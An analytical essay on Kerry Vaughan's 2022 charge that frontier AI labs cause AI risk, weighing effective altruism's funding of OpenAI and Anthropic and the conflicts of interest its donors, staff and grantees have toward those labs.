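# Kerry Vaughan's critique of effective altruism's closeness to frontier AI labs

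## Kerry Vaughan and the charge that AI labs cause the danger

Kerry Vaughan, also known as Kerry Vaughan-Rowe, worked from 2014 to 2019 at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism (EA) movement. In 2022, Vaughan became a public critic of the companies building advanced AI. Effective altruists try to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. Some work on global health or farm animal welfare, and others work on risks from AI because they think a sufficiently capable system could kill or permanently disempower humanity.

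That worry centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They do both capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, and safety work, which aims to keep those systems from causing serious harm. EA's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has long paid for safety work and made a grant to OpenAI in 2017. So a critic of the labs who came out of EA was criticising people whom many in the movement knew, funded or worked with.

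### From movement builder to critic

A short biography on the movement's website, *Kerry Vaughan*, lists a doctorate in philosophy focused on applied ethics and value theory, a period as a professional poker player, and a job running technology and innovation at a $1.5 billion foundation. In EA, Vaughan led the Effective Altruism Outreach team until it merged into CEA, worked on the EA Global conferences, and later headed EA Grants and individual outreach.

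Vaughan also helped to launch EA Funds, which lets donors pool their money by cause and have a specialist choose the charities. In *EA Funds beta launch*, Vaughan (2017) told donors that Open Philanthropy staff would manage all four of the first funds. Vaughan acknowledged that giving a few people control of more money could narrow the range of worldviews behind the grants and introduce bias. If the funds continued after their three-month trial, CEA planned to reduce Open Philanthropy staff to at most half of the fund managers. The post doesn't mention AI labs, but it shows that Vaughan had thought about concentrated funding as an insider five years before criticising the labs in public.

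After leaving CEA, Vaughan joined Leverage Research, which the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, describes as a nonprofit that studies early-stage science. Leverage had a poor reputation among many effective altruists. In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member, published an account of a traumatic time there, and some forum commenters called the organisation a cult. Vaughan disputed this portrayal, citing a long account by another former employee and an inquiry by a board member.

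In November 2022, as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Vaughan wrote that people in EA had known for years of troubling conduct at Alameda Research, the trading firm of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. One commenter responded by bringing up Vaughan's employer, Leverage. Vaughan answered that opinions of Leverage had no bearing on what had happened at Alameda in 2018, but in the same discussion conceded having been too broad in describing who in "EA leadership" knew.

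The answer also holds, up to a point, for the argument about AI labs, because whether that argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it. But readers have to take Vaughan's descriptions of how people in EA think partly on trust, so Vaughan's history with the movement and employer's disagreements with it are relevant to judging them.

### The June 2022 threads

In Twitter threads of 13 and 14 June 2022, Vaughan called the AGI labs "the cause" of the problem that AI safety faces, and extended the charge to anyone who removes a bottleneck on the way to AGI. Vaughan claimed to be well placed to make this charge, as someone who knew EA well but was now independent of it. Searches turn up only the opening posts of these threads, so the argument below is a reconstruction. Its third step relies on a summary by Spencer Greenberg, an entrepreneur and mathematician who brought the dispute to a wider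 audience.

1. AGI could be catastrophic, and nobody yet knows how to make it safe.
2. The labs bring AGI closer.
3. People who know this and build it anyway are acting recklessly.

Many people in EA already accepted the first premise. The second changes where the problem lies. Safety researchers usually describe the problem as technical: how to make a very capable system pursue the goals its makers intend. On that description, the danger resembles an approaching asteroid, and everyone who works on it, inside a lab or out, is on the same side. Vaughan's wording draws attention to human decisions. AGI arrives only if people build it, and those people and their employers can be identified.

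The extension to bottlenecks makes the charge much broader and harder to apply. Progress in AI depends on chips, data, money, talent and research ideas, so an investor or a hardware engineer can remove a bottleneck without joining a lab. A safety researcher whose technique makes a model reliable enough to sell can arguably do so too. In the opening posts, Vaughan sets no threshold for how large a contribution must be to count, so "cause" covers both a chief executive who decides to train a larger model and a student who publishes a modest improvement in efficiency. Few people would blame the two equally. The labs also dispute how much difference any one of them makes, and their standard reply is that less careful rivals would build AGI if they stopped.

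The charge gets its moral force from the third premise. Recklessness, in law and in ordinary speech, means taking a serious risk that one knows about and cannot justify. A person who should have noticed the risk but did not is negligent, which is usually a lesser fault. So the charge, as Greenberg summarised it, depends on what the people at the labs know.

### Did the people at the labs know?

Greenberg asked his followers what they thought of Vaughan's criticism, and of the fact that Vaughan was making it. Michael Page welcomed the conversation but rejected its premise. Page wrote that people building AI were mostly unaware of the risks because nobody had made the case for those risks very clearly, and that effective altruists tended to assume the danger instead of arguing for it. Page added that anyone who claims that building a certain machine will kill everyone rightly carries a high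 burden of proof.

This answer surprised Vaughan, who asked about OpenAI in particular. Vaughan had assumed that people there discussed existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival) fairly widely, because worry about it seemed to have been fundamental to the company's creation. Page joked about inserting the necessary caveats and replied that, in short, they did not.

The exchange shows that Vaughan reached the third premise, at least for OpenAI, by inferring employees' beliefs from the founders' stated reasons. If Page was right, the inference fails, and most of the staff were not knowingly gambling with anyone's life. But Page's answer was one person's impression, given in a few words on social media and not backed by a survey of OpenAI's staff. Some informal support came from a commenter who knew a couple of people at DeepMind and said that neither was primarily motivated by reducing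 civilisation-level risks. That comment concerns motives, though, and a researcher can know that a risk exists and still have joined for the science or the pay.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, doubted that clearer explanations would have helped. He argued that it is very hard to convince people that their own job does more harm than good, and quoted the old line about a man whose salary depends on his not understanding something. If that is the explanation, the lab staff have only a weak excuse, because someone who avoids finding out about a danger when the answer might cost them money is closer to reckless than to innocent. But the same theory is easy to assert about almost anyone. Salaried safety researchers have their own reasons to believe that the danger is real, and so do critics with a public following. One way to show that pay was the cause would be to find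 that researchers with less to lose accepted the arguments more readily, but Habryka offered no such comparison.

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AGI for two decades, disagreed with both Page and Habryka. He answered Page by pointing to a huge amount of introductory material, written in every style and for every kind of reader, and he thought the case was strong enough to meet even a high burden of proof. He argued against Habryka that salaries were only a small part of the explanation, because machine learning researchers could talk about AGI far more than they did without coming close to resigning, and many of them had other excellent jobs open to them.

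Bensinger thought the slow spread of the arguments held the field back. In his account, researchers who came to take AGI seriously usually kept quiet about it. The subject sounded like science fiction, colleagues might take it as an attack on their field, and scientists have little practice in holding back research because of what it may lead to decades later. He said researchers avoided the topic by quarrelling over whether "AGI" was the right word, placing the large effects in an unspecified "someday", or saying that the future was not a scientist's business. He wanted people to say bluntly what they believed, so that the subject would stop sounding strange.

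A reader of Bensinger's argument gave an account that fits this description, though it points to a different remedy. The reader had worked in the AI lab of a large technology company, in a group that was not building anything much like AGI. Mentioning AGI safety there, even over lunch, was a faux pas because it distracted from the work, implied that the work was harmful, and marked the speaker as belonging to an unfashionable crowd. The reader concluded that most engineers take their moral cues from what their peers reward and punish, so good arguments do little. A second reader, also from a big technology company, gave a more mundane explanation. Colleagues there found it so hard to make their models do anything useful that they could not imagine one improving itself.

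These anecdotes come from outside the labs that Vaughan accused. But if the first reader is right, they support Vaughan in one respect. Public moral criticism changes what peers reward and punish, so it might influence people whom another essay on the dangers of AGI would not.

### Whether ignorance is an excuse

Bensinger had an answer that would hold even if Page was right about the staff, because it does not depend on anyone's state of mind. He argued that people who build a machine have a duty to check their own work. They should need less persuading than others to investigate a serious danger, but just as much evidence to accept that it is real. He borrowed an illustration from the planning of a toll bridge, in which a cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, in heavier vehicles. A plan for AGI should survive the one-in-five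 possibilities, though it need not survive every one-in-a-million possibility.

On this view, the engineer who never looked into the question is negligent. That is a weaker charge than Vaughan's, and it fits a junior researcher better. Whether it holds depends on what a reasonable person in that job would have looked into, and by Bensinger's own account the whole profession treated the subject as faintly embarrassing. When nobody around a new recruit raises a risk, the recruit's silence is easier to forgive, and the people who shaped the profession's attitude deserve more of the blame.

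At the labs, those people were the founders, and the plea of ignorance mostly fails for them. One participant in the discussion asked whether OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were not led or founded by some of the earliest people to take AI risk seriously. If Page's account of OpenAI was accurate, the participant added, then people who had started a company to reduce the risk had failed to make sure that the staff they hired believed in the risk. Someone replied that OpenAI may not have been able to insist on that belief and still attract the best researchers. That may explain the founders' hiring, but it doesn't show that they were unaware of the danger.

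Bensinger thought the origins of OpenAI were more complicated than the question implied. As he understood it, Elon Musk had feared what DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis might do with AGI, while Sam Altman had wanted to work on AI regardless of the risk. He thought the founders did not understand the danger well at first, but that Altman and others at the company had since come to understand it much better. If so, the charge of recklessness applies less strongly to the decision to start OpenAI in 2015 than to each later decision to continue.

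Other evidence supports the view that Altman, at least, knew the arguments. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) traces his decision to found OpenAI to the same writings about AI doom that alarmed the company's critics. On 8 June 2022, five days before Vaughan's first thread, Altman tweeted about "AGI Ruin", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky listing reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He disagreed with plenty of it but called it important and well worth reading, according to the copy of the tweet on the aggregator upcarta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-wrote a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning systems that is on Bensinger's own reading list.

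None of this proves that the founders thought catastrophe likely. Altman's tweet shows that he knew the argument and only partly agreed with it. But recklessness requires only awareness of a serious chance of catastrophe, and a founder who gives that chance as the reason for starting a company has admitted being aware of it. Such a founder can defend the decision only by justifying the risk, usually by claiming that rivals would be less careful or that a lab that worries about safety will handle AGI better than one that does not. Vaughan's word for the founders is accurate unless that justification works, in which case they were right to take a risk they knew about.

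The excuse for the staff has also weakened over time. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an open letter supporting an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed it, as did five of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Signing the letter does not commit anyone to Vaughan's first premise, and the signatures are not evidence of what a new engineer at OpenAI knew in 2022. But they make it hard for someone joining a frontier lab now to claim to be unaware of the subject.

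### A shift in opinion by August

Vaughan returned to the subject on 30 August 2022, after Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, had published a partial defence of the company on LessWrong. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Hilton listed five beliefs about the company that he considered wrong, including that its leaders were dismissive of existential risk. Hilton also confirmed that most OpenAI researchers had not joined mainly to reduce that risk. Both points fit the June exchange, which had suggested that the leaders knew the argument and that most of the staff had come for other reasons. They also make the leaders' position more awkward, since a reader who shares Vaughan's premises will not be reassured that the people in charge take the danger seriously and build anyway.

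The reception was partly hostile. One commenter compared the post to the tobacco company Philip Morris promising a smoke-free future. Another thought the comparison overstated, but agreed that the post had an effect much like "safetywashing", the use of safety talk to improve a company's image. The same commenter complained that hardly anyone held three of the five misconceptions. Vaughan took this as a sign that people were coming to see building AGI as morally dubious. The evidence was a comment thread on a site whose readers had worried about AGI for longer than almost anyone, and many of them had friends at the company they were criticising.

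## Whether effective altruism helped build OpenAI and Anthropic

If the labs cause the danger, as Vaughan argued, then the people who helped build them share the blame, and Vaughan's remark about bottlenecks would extend it to the donors and investors who paid for the work. Applied to EA, the charge contains three claims: people in the movement gave the labs money, the money made a difference, and the difference was harmful. Published records mostly show who gave what. Whether the money mattered depends on what would have happened without it, and people close to the events disagree about that. Vaughan's opening posts mention neither the 2017 OpenAI grant nor Anthropic's investors, so the arguments below come from other people.

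### The 2017 grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for recommending a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit little more than a year old. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this grant. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years as general support, to spend as it liked. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Good Ventures also lists the grant. It is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and Open Philanthropy's main source of money.

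Open Philanthropy described most of OpenAI's work at the time as advancing the state of the art. EA money therefore paid for capabilities work, whatever the donors hoped to gain.

Open Philanthropy hoped to gain influence, and expected the main benefits to come from the partnership rather than from anything the money would buy. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to press for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to meet leading researchers and to make safety work more respectable among them. It explained the grant's unusual size by forecasting that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important and have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. The forecast about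 OpenAI's importance has held up well.

Open Philanthropy's main argument for the grant was not about speeding up OpenAI, and the grant's defenders often point out that this was never its purpose. But Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would expect general support for OpenAI to be "likely beneficial on its own". In its published reasoning, it did not weigh the possibility that a richer OpenAI would bring dangerous AI closer, which one EA Forum commenter later called perhaps the most important downside.

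Open Philanthropy described one disagreement with OpenAI, which at its launch had emphasised distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risk, but might also increase it if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse and accidents. OpenAI had since published material closer to this view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreements, although it would not be surprised by new ones.

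The two organisations also had close personal ties. OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. It also wrote that it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates for a partnership largely because of its technical advisers' views, so some of that advice may have come from employees of the organisation it was about to fund.

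### Would OpenAI have managed without the money?

Years later, someone on the EA Forum asked what Open Philanthropy had done with its board seat. The fullest reply came from a now-anonymous commenter who had reread correspondence from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. The commenter put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". They thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and brought forward both its 2019 fundraising round and the creation of its for-profit company, or that the original donors might have given more.

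The estimate that the grant had zero effect on OpenAI's existence is plausible, since OpenAI had been operating for more than a year when Open Philanthropy announced it. But few critics claim that OpenAI would not exist without the grant. Another participant pointed out that they suspect it would have had less money, or worse terms from investors, and would have advanced more slowly. This participant asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it could have raised the money on better terms. The anonymous commenter replied that young organisations routinely offer seats to large backers, and that Altman would have loved to have Open Philanthropy involved but would not have minded much if it declined. In the commenter's view, the grant had almost no effect on how fast OpenAI advanced, and may even have slowed it.

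A third participant doubted that money and research success can be separated so clearly. OpenAI was trying to train groundbreaking neural networks, and nobody could predict which experiments would work. A lab with money left after a failed experiment can adjust it and try again. With less money, OpenAI might have had nothing impressive to show Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019. The anonymous commenter answered that to survive, OpenAI only needed a result good enough to raise another $30 million at some valuation, rather than a billion-dollar result. In theory, it could also call on its founding donors, who had pledged up to $1 billion. The commenter had served on the board of another AI research company, Vicarious, and had seen investors fund it because they liked the story and saw some smaller milestones.

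The grant was 3 percent of the $1 billion pledged, but a $10 million payment was a much larger share of OpenAI's annual expenses. Cloud computing cost OpenAI $7.9 million in 2017, a quarter of its functional expenses, so the year's total was about $31.6 million and $10 million was nearly a third of it. In 2018 the non-profit's expenses rose to $51 million, according to Fortune (2026), so a payment of the same size covered about a fifth.

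The amount pledged is a less useful basis for comparison than the amount received, because most of the pledge never arrived. In a post about its dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI (2024) said the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy's grant was about 22 percent of that total of roughly $135 million. Musk had promised in an email to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". In his lawsuit against OpenAI, he put his donations at $38 million, Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on whether he had backed off his commitment, in an exchange that Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes as heated.

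Altman testified that Musk stopped giving $5 million a quarter when he did not get his way over the company's structure, and that this left OpenAI with very little time before its money ran out, according to The Mendocino Voice. OpenAI dates the cut to late 2017, in the first year of Open Philanthropy's grant. But Reid Hoffman, another early donor, covered salaries and operations, and Altman testified that he and co-founder Greg Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable investors. This is good evidence that other donors would have stepped in if Open Philanthropy had not, unless most of the $50 million was Open Philanthropy's own.

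The third participant made the argument about luck and money more precise by comparing OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing an extremely impressive model. The chance of at least one success in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If other donors pay for *m* draws, the 30 that Open Philanthropy paid for raise the chance of success by 0.99ᵐ × (1 − 0.99³⁰).

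| Draws that others pay for | Chance of success without the grant | Chance with the grant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 26.0% | 26.0 points |
| 100 | 63.4% | 72.9% | 9.5 points |
| 970 | 99.994% | 99.996% | 0.0015 points |

If OpenAI had received the whole $1 billion, there would be 970 other draws, and the grant would be worth almost nothing to OpenAI. But the sums OpenAI reports having received leave about $105 million from other donors, in which case the grant adds about 9 points. If those donors would have replaced two-thirds of the grant, they would have paid for 125 draws without it. The grant then added only ten draws, and the gain falls to 2.7 points.

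These percentages show how heavily the result depends on the money OpenAI could actually reach. They are not estimates of what happened, because the 1 percent is invented, researchers learn from failed experiments, and an early success brings in money for more attempts. The financial record supports the third participant on how much money was available, since the pledges were a poor guide and a gift of $30 million was not trivial. The gift probably helped OpenAI somewhat, though by less than its share of the budget suggests, because others would have supplied part of the money.

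The hope that the grant slowed OpenAI by delaying its shift to a for-profit model has less support. OpenAI's leaders concluded in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, and by the end of that year they and Musk had agreed that they needed a for-profit company. Without the grant, OpenAI might have had to make the change some months earlier, but $10 million a year was too little to remove the need for it.

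### What the board seat achieved

Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents. He guessed that another company would otherwise exist in its place, and that it would probably be less interested in the risks. He regarded the grant itself as a separate matter, since much of its point was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. The transcript is garbled where he gives his overall verdict, but he seems to have counted the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones.

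The usual defences are in some tension. If OpenAI could easily have done without the money, the threat of losing it gave Karnofsky little power over the company, and he had to rely on persuasion for whatever he achieved. Persuasion could have worked, since a director who attends meetings every week can keep raising a subject that others would rather avoid. The anonymous commenter described his role in much this way, saying that he kept room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them.

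Outsiders can't check how well the seat worked. Another commenter recalled hearing from an Open Philanthropy staff member that it had led to positive changes, which a non-disclosure agreement kept secret. That may be true, but the report is second-hand. Open Philanthropy had promised in 2017 to ask whether the partnership made concrete differences to what OpenAI did.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped launch a competitor, Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year, and some forum users assumed that Karnofsky had endorsed her as his successor. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and Toner and Tasha McCauley, the directors with the clearest EA ties, left the board. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information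 about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible to know how well they worked. If so, the directors lacked the information they needed to do the job that Open Philanthropy had negotiated for Karnofsky.

Forum users have argued over how much this failure counts against the original decision. One defender noted that prediction markets had shown a plausible chance that Altman would stay away, in which case the board's power would have looked real. Another thought the mistake was letting the seats go after paying so much for one. Both points bear on whether Open Philanthropy could have foreseen the outcome in 2017, but neither changes the fact that by the end of 2023 the influence was gone and OpenAI was still operating.

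Whether the grant did more harm than good depends on how much it sped up the AI race and how much it focused OpenAI on alignment, and nobody has measured either effect. A defender on the forum suggested that it would be worth making the race 0.001 percent faster to make OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment. A critic replied that the harm from a 0.1 percent speed-up might already outweigh the same benefit, but was uncertain enough that a decent counterargument could change their mind. Another user thought that the real speed-up was much larger than 0.001 percent. The money could also have funded other work, and a critic on LessWrong estimated that $30 million could have run a group the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for roughly a decade.

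### Staff and ideas

Several participants thought the money mattered less than the people. Open Philanthropy lent OpenAI credibility by joining its board, and effective altruists went to work there, some on safety and some on capabilities. One commenter guessed that people with EA motives at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The commenter acknowledged that this estimate was higher than most others' and added that most of those people would have worked there without the grant. If even the low end is right, though, the movement's largest contribution to OpenAI was its members' labour, not the $30 million grant.

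Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, goes further back, arguing in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* that without the people who warned about AGI there would probably be no race to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, where DeepMind's future founders spoke in 2010. After the event, Demis Hassabis asked Peter Thiel, another co-founder of the summit, for money, and Thiel gave $1.85 million. Altman has written that Yudkowsky interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

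This is good evidence that warnings about AGI led some people to build it, but weaker evidence about EA's role. Torres treats effective altruists and rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings, as closely related. The two groups do overlap, but in 2010 EA was barely a year old and concerned mainly with global poverty. Torres also acknowledges that Altman was partly teasing a critic. The claim that there would otherwise be no race leaves out the large technology companies, which had strong commercial reasons to pursue AI once neural networks began to work well.

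### The founding of Anthropic

Effective altruism's role in building Anthropic is clearer. Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees, including his sister, founded the company in 2021. Torres describes Amodei as a member of the EA movement. Torres also quotes a New York Times report that many of the company's early hires were effective altruists and that much of its start-up funding came from wealthy technology executives with EA ties.

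Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to EA and rationalist causes, led Anthropic's first major investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Torres puts Tallinn's share at $25 million, about a fifth. Moskovitz, whose fortune had also paid for the OpenAI grant, joined the same round. In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, and Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that most of it came from rationalists and effective altruists. About $500 million came from FTX, whose founder, Bankman-Fried, was then EA's most famous donor. FTX therefore supplied around 71 percent of the $704 million raised in the two rounds, while Open Philanthropy contributed about 22 percent of OpenAI's charitable income.

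Much of the defence of the OpenAI grant does not apply to Anthropic. OpenAI was already running when Open Philanthropy made its grant, while Anthropic took money from Tallinn and Moskovitz in the year it was founded. The sums were also too large to call marginal.

The claim that someone else would have funded Anthropic is more plausible. Its founders included some of the people behind GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known language model at the time, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, invested alongside Tallinn. A team like that could probably have raised some money from ordinary investors. Amazon's later commitment of $4 billion is weaker evidence than it seems, because by then ChatGPT's success had led the whole industry to believe that language models would make money. FTX invested $500 million before that, when few others would have put so much into a young research company with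 no product on sale. Without EA's backers, Anthropic would probably still have started, but with less computing power, and it would have caught up with its rivals later or not at all.

The founders would be harder to replace than the investors. Alexander describes them as safety researchers who left OpenAI to build a more safety-conscious alternative. That motive owes a good deal to the ideas EA had spread. Some of them might otherwise have stayed and improved OpenAI's models, so OpenAI lost part of what Anthropic gained. This limits the harm one can attribute to the split but doesn't eliminate it, because Anthropic's investors also paid for computers and new staff, and a capable rival gives every other lab a reason to hurry.

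Karnofsky defended OpenAI by comparing it with a less careful company that would have existed in its place. Anthropic didn't replace another lab, since OpenAI and DeepMind kept operating. Anthropic's backers in 2021 and 2022 were therefore funding an additional competitor, which they could justify only by what it would do differently from the others.

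## Whether ties to the labs weaken effective altruism's independence on AI policy

Some of EA's main donors hold a large stake in Anthropic through early investments, and they also fund much of the work on how governments should regulate AI. It is therefore fair to ask whether the movement's members can judge and criticise the labs without being swayed by money, jobs, friendship or the wish for access.

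On 27 July 2022, Vaughan argued that effective altruism relies on deference, the habit of adopting the views of people thought to know better. On 4 August, Vaughan wrote that effective altruists avoid warning the public for fear of alienating the top labs, and on 31 August that Open Philanthropy's money had made the community more respectable and cautious. Vaughan also told those still in the movement that "now is not the time for moral cowardice", as quoted by Gaensbauer on the EA Forum.

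People who stay quiet out of cowardice know what they ought to say, but someone who defers to a senior colleague has absorbed that colleague's confidence in a lab and isn't hiding a different view. A funder may be cautious for its own political reasons, without any influence from a lab. Later critics have also pointed to owning shares in a lab, hoping for a job at one, and having friends or a spouse who work there, all of which could also make people less critical of the labs.

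Ties to the labs would make the movement quiet about them, but so would a sincere belief that private persuasion works better than public alarm. People who think a lab can build AGI safely are also more likely to invest in it or work there, so the opinion may have come before the tie. Showing that a tie changed someone's position requires a comparison, such as the same person before and after acquiring the tie, the same funder's treatment of two labs, or two people who agree about the danger but have different amounts to lose. Without such a comparison, someone would have to admit to having held back.

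### Shares in Anthropic

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each co-founder held about 240 million shares before the offering. At the offer price, those shares are worth about $20 billion per co-founder, or $140 billion in total.

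Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, also invested early in Anthropic. His stake was expected to be worth billions, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. He had also been a board observer, who attends meetings but has no vote.

Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic has grown, but he has posted several times that the company, and AI generally, is advancing too quickly for society to control. This counts against the crudest form of the charge, that investors talk up their holdings. But his grants are a better test of his independence than his posts, because voicing worry costs a shareholder very little, while funding a successful campaign against training larger models could cost billions.

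Anthropic's founders say they will donate 80 percent of their equity, and the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At the offer price, the founders' pledge is worth about $112 billion and the company's about $70 billion. Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* and predicts that billions will reach the movement. The founders could give to hospitals or universities instead, but Habryka has estimated spending on the whole AI safety field at about $400 million a year, so even 1 percent of their pledge would cover it for nearly three years.

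Giving the money away removes most of the donor's private gain, but it spreads the conflict of interest to the recipients, because the value of the gifts will rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. A nonprofit hoping for a gift could expect half as much if it campaigned successfully for a law that halved the share price.

Anthropic chose a stricter standard for its own overseers. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's directors, and Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the trust's members as "financially disinterested". Neither Moskovitz nor any of the founders could serve under that standard, and a nonprofit leader counting on the founders' gifts would be a doubtful choice.

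### Marriage and friendship

Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has joined the company himself (Fortune, 2025). He has disclosed the marriage and the financial interest it gives him in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Lichtenberg found in Anthropic's filing that Daniela Amodei's 241 million shares include about 264,500 stock options and share awards belonging to her husband, Karnofsky. At $83 each, these would be worth at most $22 million, roughly a thousandth of the couple's total, though the count leaves out awards that vest later. Karnofsky's job at Anthropic therefore added little to the financial interest he has had through his marriage since the company's founding in 2021, when he was still helping to lead EA's largest funder.

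The years before Karnofsky's move are therefore more troubling for EA's independence than the years since. An employee's defence of an employer is easy to discount, and he no longer has a say in which of the company's critics receive Open Philanthropy's money. But his opinion of Anthropic, even if honest, can no longer serve as an outside check on the company.

Friendships are harder to trace than financial ties. Citing the economist Bryan Caplan, a critic of Open Philanthropy argued on LessWrong that friends are often a bigger conflict of interest than money, and found it troubling that senior people at the funder were friends with senior people at Anthropic. A funder can disclose or sell its shares, but it can hardly ask its staff to give up their friends. It can keep staff out of decisions that affect those friends.

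Habryka said that METR, which tests the labs' models for dangerous abilities, and the Alignment Research Center had gone further and mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's grants to limit conflicts of interest. They instead took a large share of the money available from other donors, which left other organisations more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

### Jobs and access

A LessWrong commenter who wanted more criticism of the labs described how the hope of a job discourages it. Many people entering AI safety would like to work at a lab one day for the high pay, the prestige and the chance to influence the technology directly. They expect that a reputation for attacking the labs would keep them from being hired. So the strongest critics tend to be people who have already given up on working at one.

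The commenter found it easier to criticise the labs after spending time in London and Washington, away from the San Francisco Bay Area. This before-and-after comparison covers only one person, and the commenter conceded that someone who moved in the opposite direction might feel the reverse.

*Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the EA Forum, describes someone at a top AI company who agreed with a 2025 public statement on superintelligence but did not sign it for fear of the professional consequences. This is what the critics allege, but it is one anonymous case and concerns someone already employed at a lab. The same post warns that it would be too simple to predict people's views from corporate funding.

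Others have accepted the financial cost of leaving. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before Coxon's equity was due to vest, and warned that the labs were gambling with humanity's survival. The case shows that lab employees can break their financial ties, though they may have to give up unvested equity to do so.

Vaughan emphasised the wish for access to the labs on 4 August, and its effect is easiest to test where access has ended. Open Philanthropy lost its influence at OpenAI after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. Habryka thought it then became fairly relaxed about criticism of OpenAI, because it had no relationship left to protect. He thought criticising Anthropic still carried a slight risk, particularly for critics who said outright that the company was harmful or should stop, and that mixing praise with complaint was safer.

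Testing Vaughan's charge requires a comparison between two labs, and this one tends to support him. But OpenAI had given people new reasons to criticise it, so they might have become harsher even if the friendship had survived. Habryka was also giving his own impression of the funder's attitudes, and he runs an organisation that he said could no longer get money from that funder.

By contrast, the creator of AI Lab Watch, a website that grades the labs on safety, found senior people in AI safety overwhelmingly positive about the project and was confident that Open Philanthropy liked good criticism of the labs. The commenter who had complained about jobs replied that grades in ten categories do not threaten a lab much, but that challenging the whole approach of letting labs write their own safety policies would. The commenter thought that effective altruists received such challenges less warmly.

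### Dependence on one funder

The best evidence for Vaughan's remark of 31 August is testimony about what Open Philanthropy would not fund. Habryka listed organisations that had shaped the field and that he believed could no longer get Open Philanthropy grants, including Bensinger's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought the funder now supported only people who wouldn't say weird or controversial things in public or annoy its potential allies. He said it didn't have to state this as a rule, because people who missed the hint received less money.

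A second critic, with a background in policy, was more comfortable with political caution but still disappointed. This critic had seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain the danger of AGI plainly to policymakers. As the critic understood it, Open Philanthropy thought the messengers were too inexperienced and could do damage. That concern can be sound, since a clumsy campaign may put officials off the subject for years, and the critic acknowledged that some of the gatekeeping may have prevented harm. The critic also credited Open Philanthropy with starting the careers of several leaders in AI policy, and thought the blocking had become less severe over time.

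The same critic saw a bias toward trusting the labs in Open Philanthropy's support for responsible scaling policies, in which a lab promises to test its models and add safeguards as they become more capable. The labs write and enforce these policies themselves, which would appeal to a funder that wanted to stay on good terms with them. The policies would also appeal to a funder that doubted whether legislators would act in time.

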